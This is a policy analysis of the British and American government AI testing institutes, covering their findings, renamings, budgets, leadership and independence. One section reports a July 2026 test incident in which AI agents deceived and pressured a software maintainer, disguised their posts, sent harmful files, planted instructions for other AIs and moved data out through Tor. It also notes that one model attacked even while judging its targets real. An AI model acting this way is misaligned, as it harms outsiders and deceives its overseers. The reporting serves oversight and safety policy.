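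A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is weaker evidence of safety when the model is open-weight. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testing for misuse works only if the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Testers have an advantage with a closed model because they can get special access. Once the weights are public, attackers can study the same model for as long as they like and retrain it. The Kimi K3 test therefore supports a ranking under equal conditions, but it could not have shown that the model was safe to release.

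### Did developers fix what the testers found?

In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior British technology minister, told Parliament that testing by the UK's AI Security Institute had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) had already credited the institute with helping companies to fix flaws before wide use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri base their count of "dozens of vulnerabilities" on the annual report of the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

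That report describes the institute's activity better than its effects. DSIT (2026) states that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and names the publication of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a key achievement of the year. The department lists the institute's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust". Its only indicator for that outcome is the share of adults who report encountering potentially harmful content online, which the institute's model testing does not affect.

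The developers have been more specific. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that the US institute had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Combined with another technique, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also credited the UK institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes.

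That month, Anthropic similarly reported that government testers had found a way to disguise harmful exchanges from its filters, and that it had restructured its safeguards in response.

These cases are good evidence that the testers are competent, because they found problems that well-funded security teams had missed. The cases are weaker evidence for testing before release, because the US institute had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found those two flaws in the version already on the market. Both companies also benefit from being seen to cooperate, and may be slower to publicise the reports they ignored. Outsiders cannot work out what share of the institutes' findings led to a fix.

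### Has an institute's finding held up a release?

There is much less public evidence that testing has delayed deployment. The British government says the institute's findings inform decisions about deployment, but that could mean anything from cancelling a launch to mentioning the findings in a briefing.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, is the most obvious case where government testing might have affected a release, but the link is uncertain. Anthropic announced the restriction before the UK institute published its results, and had its own evidence of the model's hacking skills. The American restrictions of June 2026 changed how Anthropic and OpenAI released their models, but they came from the administration, and it is unclear whether the US institute's tests had any part in them.

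Some delays, especially short ones, may have gone unreported. A developer that needs an extra week to repair a safeguard has no reason to announce it. But the institutes have carried out dozens of tests since 2023, and if long delays were common, at least one would probably be public by now, because a company that held back a profitable product on a government tester's advice would have gotten good publicity by saying so.

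The national institutes have shown that they can find reasons for concern, but not that a developer will hold back a finished model because of them. An institute without legal powers can hardly be blamed for this, since it can only advise. But supporters of an international body often want something stronger than advice, such as a threshold at which a release has to stop.

### Inspect, the software that others adopted

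The UK institute has most clearly influenced other organisations through Inspect, the free testing software it released in spring 2024. A tester supplies a set of problems, the tools the model may use and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the test on the chosen model and fully records each attempt. Another team can use the same files to repeat the test on a different model.

The institute has kept adding to it. In November 2024 it began publishing ready-made tests, and in August 2025 it added tools for isolating the agents under test from other computers. In October 2026 it added a program for reading the records of long tests, which AISI's *Transect* (2026) describes. A final score shows little about what an agent tried or where it got stuck, and an expert can need a great deal of time to read a long record by hand.

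Inspect's outside users include METR, which had built its own testing software before moving to the British tool. METR probably switched because it thought Inspect was better, so DSIT's description of Inspect as "an international reference point for AI evaluations" seems fair.

Inspect spread without a treaty or access agreement, and because its code is public, users could keep running it even if Britain closed the institute. Somebody would still have to maintain it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think making it an industry standard would take sustained government support. Two teams using Inspect can still get results that aren't comparable, because they can choose different tasks, budgets and instructions. But using the same software removes one common reason for results to differ, which would help any organization that had to combine the work of many countries.

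The institute hopes to spread more of its practices in this way. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offered to work with developers on methods that could later become formal standards, but said it was not trying to impose requirements.

### The incident at the UK institute

On 4 August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people between 25 and 28 July, during one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* is the main account of these events.

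The institute was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network, with an older one. In 122 runs across the two ranges, it asked seven models to solve a hacking challenge. The testers had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both steps were common practice, because the aim was to measure what a capable attacker could do with a model.

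In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

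| Model | Test runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The count for Mythos 5, nine runs out of 43, should not be read as a rate of about one in five, because the runs were not independent of one another. One agent left public messages and login details for others working on the same challenge, later agents found and used them, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity.

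On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, the team had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI conceded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because of any technical barrier.

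In July 2026 the agents used the internet connection that the testers had given them, without breaking out of their test environment. The institute had taken the danger of a breakout seriously, and in March had published a benchmark to measure whether agents could escape. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs live. In some runs a faulty instruction also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

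In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated for the institute whether the model knew it was dealing with real people, by rebuilding the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

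This weakens the most comforting explanation, that the model honestly misunderstood a confusing test. It also gives testers a reason not to dismiss bad behaviour whenever a model's notes describe the situation as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. It described this as the first phase of the work.

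The pause did not stop all work on new models. On 28 September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The institute's own failure had led to the new test within two months. OpenAI released Astra that month, and it is unclear whether the company had seen the result first.

### Should one body run the most dangerous tests?

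The incident could support arguments for or against an international tester. Dangerous tests need skilled security staff, and a large shared body could afford more of them than most countries. But the UK institute detected the problem within about three days and published an account a week later. Other testing set-ups have done worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which the company's models got into real outside systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

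All four of Anthropic's cases, however, occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A body that tested every frontier model would repeat any mistake in its testing across all of them. It would need outside reviewers with the power to inspect its systems, as the UK institute recognised when it asked METR to examine the July incident.

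With a single tester, one pause could also stop all testing. Britain's riskiest cyber tests were on hold for about two months, a long time when new models arrive every few weeks. During that period, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it had withheld from the institute. The pause may or may not have contributed to that decision, but American testers were able to examine the model. If one international body had been the only one running such tests, a two-month pause would have left governments with no independent results.

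Theft is a further risk, because testers may handle versions of a model without its usual protections. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a study by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the study's main criticism is that there is no common framework for granting or withdrawing a tester's access, and no standard way of managing passwords and other credentials. An international body could replace the many current standards with one, but its staff would come from many countries, some of them rivals, and would use the most sensitive systems in the industry.

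The founders of such a body would have to decide in advance who is accountable for an accident. The UK institute is part of a government department, and ministers answer to Parliament for it. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a software maintainer harmed by a test that got out of control might have nobody to sue. The member states would also need to agree to let the body publish an embarrassing account of its own failure within days, without each state's permission.

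A shared body might provide much of its benefit without putting all the dangerous tests in one place. It could write the containment rules, inspect the laboratories that follow them and circulate accident reports, while at least two national institutes ran the tests. That would cost more than a single laboratory and give more people access to unreleased models. But one team's mistake would be less likely to spoil every result, and testing could continue while that team fixed its systems.

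## What did the renamings toward security change?

The renamings of 2025 changed the UK institute's work a little and the US institute's work more. Both institutes kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The British government ruled out work on bias and free speech and added work on crime. The American government told its institute to assess rival countries' AI and to defend American technology against foreign regulation.

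Neither change needed a vote. The members of an intergovernmental body could also argue over its mandate, so the two cases give some idea of how a few new sentences in a mandate can affect a testing programme.

### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British renaming at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

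The main addition was a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry). One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the risks of frontier models. It made only one explicit cut, saying it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle justified all this partly on economic grounds. In his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised growth, but said the benefits depended on dealing with the risks. The government expected people to adopt AI more readily if they trusted it. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore uses of AI in public services.

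Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told MPs that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, likewise said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had little work on bias to cut. Araujo and colleagues' 2024 study supports their account, finding that the first institutes' mandates covered little besides the safety of advanced systems.

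### The United States, June 2025

On 3 June, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced his plans for the institute in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators, but the remit he gave the institute was largely about national security.

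The institute would still write voluntary guidelines, make agreements with developers and test their models. The tests would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Other tasks served American interests more directly. The institute would compare American systems with those of "adversaries", track the spread of foreign AI, and look for foreign influence and backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider manipulate a system). It would also represent the United States abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and secure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

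Unlike Kyle, Lutnick did not name a subject the institute would drop. But the remit does not mention loss of human control, and the word "demonstrable" could be a reason to neglect it. In mid-2025 there was much less evidence of AI systems escaping control than of them helping hackers. A year later, after the Hugging Face hack and the incident at the UK institute, the danger of losing control would have been much easier to demonstrate.

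### The work before and after

The institute's guidance is the clearest sign of continuity in the United States. In 2024, under its original name, the institute consulted on a draft about managing the misuse of "dual-use" models, which have both beneficial and dangerous uses. The software industry's trade association, SIIA (2024), was among those that commented. In November 2026 the institute consulted on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help a model gives a person beyond what they already know, so this draft is about how to measure much the same danger.

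One project continued under all three of the institute's names. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) traces it to an agreement that the institute and the company Scale AI announced in February 2025. Scale asked which security subject to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. The resulting benchmark, published in October 2026, has 600 chemistry questions that could be asked for either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the questions right, while the best got about 67%. The models often identified a question as possibly dangerous and answered it anyway.

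Scale's test covers ambiguous requests, while earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful ones. This is ordinary safety research, and it does not depend on which country built the model.

The institute's work on measurement also grew. In early 2026 it consulted on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft meant to make test results easier to reproduce. NIST also lists a paper on the statistics of model evaluation and an agreement to help the government assess AI systems it buys. The agreement fits the commercial emphasis that Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported when the institute was renamed. The article also predicted that safety testing would continue.

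After the renaming, the institute's published reports on individual models shifted mostly to Chinese ones: DeepSeek's in September 2025 and April 2026, then GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. The published reports probably exaggerate the shift in the institute's work, because it doesn't name the models it tests privately, and those it gets under its agreements come from American companies.

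By August 2026 even the public reports had stopped, and Congress was asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The institute still publishes guidance, but without those reports outsiders can no longer tell which models it considers worth testing.

The comparison is simpler in Britain because the institute still publishes on most of its original subjects. Its work on loss of control has expanded, with the escape benchmark and the investigation of Mythos 5 in 2026. It also published its study of political persuasion ten months after the renaming, though such a large experiment takes a long time and may partly reflect the old agenda.

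| Subject | UK institute since February 2025 | US institute since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Continued and grew | Continued |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Continued | Continued, with a new chemistry benchmark |
| Loss of human control | Continued and grew | Not in the remit, but some related work |
| Political persuasion | Large study published | Not in the remit |
| Bias and free speech | Excluded by the government | Not in the remit |
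| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team | Not in the remit |
| Rival countries' AI | Some tests of Chinese models | New task, with several reports |

The American institute's work related to loss of control includes research on models that cheat in tests and, since autumn 2026, guidance on handling incidents while training and evaluating AI systems. The institute evidently could take this work on even though its remit doesn't mention loss of control. For the same reason, a future commerce secretary could stop the work without changing the remit.

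The growth in cyber testing is weak evidence that the renamings changed the institutes' work. Models became far better at hacking during these two years, so a body called a safety institute would have had just as much reason to test for it.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The next American renaming came from a government-wide order and had little to do with the institute itself. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in their letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. Within a month the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

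Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in almost every field. Trump's order uses it for anything existing law counts as artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so a simple program that recommends films could qualify. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

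The institute's remit barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six tasks from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security".

Congress may choose a different name. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the institute in law as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation" (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That name would keep the old initials, CAISI, and replace "standards" with "security". The committee postponed debate on how much money the institute needed. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House, has since predicted that Congress will refuse to use "SI" as a general term for AI, Giella reports.

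### Retreat, relabelling or a move toward national security?

Critics read the American change as a retreat from safety. In an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School and published the day after Lutnick's announcement, Paulo Carvao (2025) described a milder shift "from safety to secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. By July, Carvao saw a choice between two visions of AI governance. The old one emphasised long-term risk and public accountability, and the new one put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

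The published work on weapons and hacking doesn't support this reading. If officials had given up on safety, these tests should have shrunk, but they continued in both countries. Carvao has a better case on accountability, because the US institute stopped publishing its reports on models. But it stopped more than a year after Lutnick's announcement, after publishing several reports under the new name, so the renaming itself is unlikely to be the cause.

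Kyle and Hogarth held that the new name covered the same work, as did the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its spokesman, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relayed a statement that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". All of them had reasons to stress continuity, since a minister wants to avoid alarming researchers and a supporter of the institute wants it to survive. The later work in Britain nevertheless supports their claim, apart from the new team on crime. In America they were right about the testing but left out the new tasks.

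A stronger claim is that the label also protected the work from politicians who disliked the word "safety". This is plausible, and committee members from both parties voted unanimously for a testing body with "security" in its name, but nobody knows how they would have voted on an AI Safety Institute. By June 2026, alarm over Mythos Preview had also increased support for the bill in Congress.

The third reading is that governments moved the institutes toward national-security interests. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported the American change as a turn toward both national security and deregulation. This reading fits the remit best, because comparing adversaries' systems and resisting foreign regulation are tasks for a body that serves one country's interests. The June 2026 executive order also supports it, because the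 White House presented advanced AI there as a matter of American leadership and left the choice of models for review to the National Security Agency.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "security", which can mean protection from a danger that threatens everyone or an advantage over a rival. A test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents is useful to every government, and most of what Kyle announced was security in this first sense. Lutnick's remit included both. Even a report on an adversary's model can be useful in other countries, since a company in Brazil or India would benefit from knowing that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack. Such reports would be more useful if the US institute published as much about American models, because readers could then check whether it judged both countries' models by the same standard.

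### What a treaty could fix in place

A treaty would make this kind of change harder. Kyle made his change with a speech, and Lutnick made his with a press statement. Amending a treaty usually requires many governments to agree and then ratify the new text, so one newly elected government could not remove a subject it disliked. The House bill would protect the American institute less strongly than a treaty would, but a commerce secretary could not repeal it.

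However, a fixed text protects only what it covers. Trump's order changed the language of most federal agencies without changing the statutory definition of AI. The members of an international body could likewise deny an unpopular subject money and staff without changing the body's mandate.

A rigid text would also have drawbacks. The UK institute could turn its July 2026 incident into a new test without first getting its mandate amended. If negotiators listed only cyberattacks and weapons, as Lutnick did in his examples, an international body might lack clear authority to study agents that act against people on their own. A safer draft would name loss of control, treat the list as examples, and let members add to it without a unanimous vote.

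Bias and free speech would be harder to settle. Governments disagree about both far more than they do about nerve agents, so a treaty that left out bias and free speech would probably attract more signatures. But it wouldn't help people whom biased systems treat unfairly, and some governments might see little reason to join a body that ignored harms their citizens already face.

A security mandate also discourages sharing, which is the more serious difficulty. A government that regards a model's hacking skills as a national asset has reason to keep detailed reports on those skills from rivals. The remits already reflect this. Kyle promised protection to British citizens and "those of our allies", and the AI Security Institute says it informs policymakers in "allied governments". Lutnick wrote of "adversary" systems. A body with both the United States and China as members could not use the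 terms "allied" or "adversary".

An international testing body could have a narrower mandate, limited to dangers that all its members face, and leave assessments of rivals to national institutes. It would then need less secrecy, although findings on weapons would still require some. It might also find it harder to get money, because ministers have defended the national institutes to voters as protection for their own country. Lutnick's sixth task would still be an obstacle, because the American officials best qualified to work with such a body are under instructions to guard against foreign regulation of American technology.

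## Have budgets, staff and independence survived political change?

The British and American institutes have both outlasted the governments that founded them. The British institute has grown under three prime ministers. The American institute still tests models and has about the same budget as in 2024, but it has no permanent director, and White House officials have ordered it to stop publishing its results.

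Whether an institute has survived therefore depends on how survival is defined. An institute can still exist but lack the money and staff to do its work, or it can do the work but be unable to tell the public what it found.

| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Still exists | Still exists |
| Money | About $10 million a year, as in 2024 | £240 million pledged in 2025, a further £120 million in 2026 |
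| Leadership | No permanent director since July 2026 | Several changes, no known political dismissals |
| Publishing | Guidance continues, reports on models have stopped | Reports on models continue |

### Turnover at the American institute

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI under which the Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute. The institute belonged to the Commerce Department, so revoking the order did not close it. But Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left within weeks, and the institute's future stayed uncertain until Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave it a new remit that June.

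In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute, then dropped him within days. Accounts of the reason differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a Commerce official who said the department had changed its mind. *Third AI leader out in a year* (Straight Arrow News) reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic.

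The timing makes the second account plausible. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that a federal judge later found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power.

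If a past job at a disfavoured developer rules a candidate out, the institute will struggle to find good leaders. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many, including senior staff at the UK institute, learned at the companies that build the models.

The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks". In November the post was still vacant, and Arvind Raman, who had been director of the parent agency, NIST, only since 30 June, was doing both jobs.

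### The order to stop publishing

In early June 2026, a week after Trump signed his executive order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The institute would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

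The executive order had already moved some of the institute's work, the classified tests of hacking ability, to the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Some officials complained to the Journal that a new group was getting a job the institute already did.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. The officials were worried that people would use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed account of what a model can do might help attackers. But that is a reason to leave details out of a report, and the instruction covered whole reports. The UK institute had published its results on Mythos Preview two months earlier.

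The best-documented objection came from Trump's own party. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that open findings help American researchers and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and said little about the public's right to know. He also supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with the institute.

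The halt was only partial at first, since the results of the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 became public in July. Officials might have been more relaxed about reports on Chinese models, but this one exception is weak evidence of a policy. By August more members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

The halt also made it harder to check what companies said about their test results. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Anthropic, while trying to get the June restrictions on its new models lifted, announced that researchers from the institute had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The institute may well have thought so, but it was under orders not to publish its own reports. Outsiders therefore had only the company's account of the findings and could not see whether the researchers had added any reservations.

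The most recent change is in who gives the institute its instructions. In an Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News, two former officials said that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not name. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute and instead pointed to the "Super Intelligence Force", a body whose creation President Trump had announced in October.

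### How large is the gap in money?

AP puts the American institute's budget at about one-eighth of the British one's. The main published figures are these:

| Date | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | UK, under Rishi Sunak | About £100 million in initial funding |
| 2024 | US, under Joe Biden | $10 million |
| June 2025 | UK spending review, under Keir Starmer | £240 million over several years |
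| Fiscal 2026 | US appropriation, under Donald Trump | Up to $10 million |
| October 2026 | UK Budget, under Andy Burnham | A further £120 million |
| Fiscal 2027–2032 | US House bill, not yet law | $20 million a year |

The British annual figure is harder to establish than the American one. The head of DSIT, the institute's parent department, praises the institute's growth at the start of the latest annual report but gives no cost. The best starting point is the 2025 spending review, in which Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged £240 million to the institute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Highways Magazine reported that the wider AI funding in that review ran for four years, from 2026–27 to 2029–30.

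If the institute's £240 million is spread evenly over the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times the American $10 million, so AP's ratio is about right on the four-year assumption. If the money has to last only three years, the American figure is about one-eleventh of the British one.

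AP's figure probably leaves out the newest British money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the additional £120 million on 24 October but gave no time period for the funding. If it were spread over the same four years as the earlier pledge, it would raise the British budget to about £90 million a year and reduce the American share to one-twelfth.

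This comparison covers only two institutes, and the American government as a whole has much more to spend on testing. The NSA and the other agencies named in the June order have their own budgets and do not disclose what they spend on frontier models. The American institute's budget may be small partly because the government decided to do the most sensitive work elsewhere.

In Congress, almost everyone who has spoken about the institute's funding wants to increase it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" for the duties it lists. He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew the right number, Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts"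 the institute can hire. That cap could matter as much as the money, because the institute's results depend on the skill of its testers.

Even if the bill passes, it will only authorise the spending, and Congress will have to provide the money in separate annual laws. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies it covers. If its funding stayed at the 2026 level, the institute would get about one dollar in every 8,000 of that total. The statement's summary supports AI research at NIST as a way to make America more competitive. The House bill would authorise $120 million over six years, less than Britain added in a single Budget.

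### Britain under three prime ministers

The UK institute has faced less disruption. Sunak's Conservative government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments had to provide "publicly accountable evaluations" because developers' own research followed no common standard. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. The institute had dozens of researchers that year and more than 100 technical staff by March 2026.

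Pay helps to explain how a government office recruited technical staff. The institute's job advertisements have offered them up to about £145,000, by adding a large allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. Frontier developers pay far more, but the allowance lets the institute compete for people willing to take a pay cut. A less friendly minister could withdraw the allowance, because it is an administrative arrangement.

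Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026, and Burnham replaced him a month later. Burnham's government gave the institute the extra £120 million three months after taking office. The change of prime minister could have hurt the institute, because Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. Chatham House, in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), also expected him to be less vocal on technology than Starmer.

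The money came after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly broken into real systems, so it may reflect public alarm more than the institute's standing. Some of the new funding also went to new bodies. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) describes a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit that will detect and respond to AI systems acting outside their controls, which is close to the institute's own work on loss of control. The unit could use the institute's research or compete with it for staff.

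Britain's institute has also changed directors. Early in 2026 it had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. By September the director was Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's AI adviser. A Labour government was evidently willing to give the job to someone who had worked for a Conservative prime minister, whereas in Washington an appointee may have lost the post just because of a former employer.

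Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Parliament has found the institute less accessible than ministers have. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation until that week. The institute was dealing with its own testing accident for part of that time, but the committee still had to wait nearly two months to arrange a meeting with a publicly funded body.

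This is encouraging evidence of durability, but the British institute has not yet faced a hard test. Only one of the two handovers, from Sunak to Starmer, brought in a different party, and both parties supported the institute. No British government has come to power promising to undo its predecessor's AI policy, as Trump did. The British record shows that an institute can thrive when successive governments want it. An international body would need stronger evidence before relying on the support of many countries for decades.

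### Canada, Japan and South Korea

Canada budgeted its C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is somewhat less than the American institute gets. Justin Trudeau's government founded the institute in November 2024, and Mark Carney, also a Liberal, replaced him as prime minister the following March. Japan changed prime minister in 2024 and again in 2025, but the same party led the government throughout. Neither country has had a political reversal that would show how secure its institute is.

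South Korea's AI safety institute continued through a much sharper political change. It opened in November 2024, a week before President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached Yoon, the Constitutional Court removed him from office, and in June 2025 voters elected his opponent, Lee Jae-myung.

In December 2024, less than two weeks after the impeachment vote, South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which gives the institute a basis in law. Parties that were bitterly divided on other matters agreed on it. However, the law took effect only in January 2026, after the new president had taken office, so it can't explain why the institute survived the crisis. A more likely reason is that neither side objected to the institute.

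### Does it help to be close to the White House?

Critics of the new American reporting line fear that officials will alter or tone down the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others told AP that being closer to Trump could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

The second view deserves serious consideration, because the institute had already lost work through its distance from the White House. The June executive order came out of a contest among senior officials. The Journal called the result a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross. The agency that houses the institute got only a consulting role. The institute might have kept the job if someone in the White House had backed it.

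The dispute over Anthropic's models in June also shows how access to power can increase an institute's influence. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick was central to the dispute and that his department's teams led the technical discussions, in which the NSA and several White House offices took part. The government lifted the restrictions after about two weeks. If the institute's tests of the safeguards helped to settle the dispute, they had more effect on the release of a model than most of its published reports have had.

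Britain is a useful comparison because its institute has close ties to political leaders. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) noted that under Starmer, Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote directly to Burnham (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and Downing Street published the letter the next day. The institute has still published its tests and an embarrassing account of its own accident.

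So an institute can be close to the head of government and still publish openly. In America, though, the reporting line began five months after an order to stop publishing, which makes it much more worrying. AP describes a fear that officials will change findings but gives no example of this happening. If they did, outsiders would have no published report to compare with the institute's later work, and an informal arrangement leaves few records of who asked for what.

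The promised money has not arrived either. The institute's allocation was still $10 million in November. Supporters can fairly answer that the arrangement was new and that Congress controls the budget. A White House request for a larger sum in the next budget would be an early sign that they were right, as would the appointment of a permanent director, which would cost the administration almost nothing.

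An international body would face a similar choice between independence and influence. No single government could easily silence a tester that answered to many governments, or remove its director in four days. But the tester would probably have less influence in Washington, where officials can decide whether an American company releases a model.

### Would a founding law have helped?

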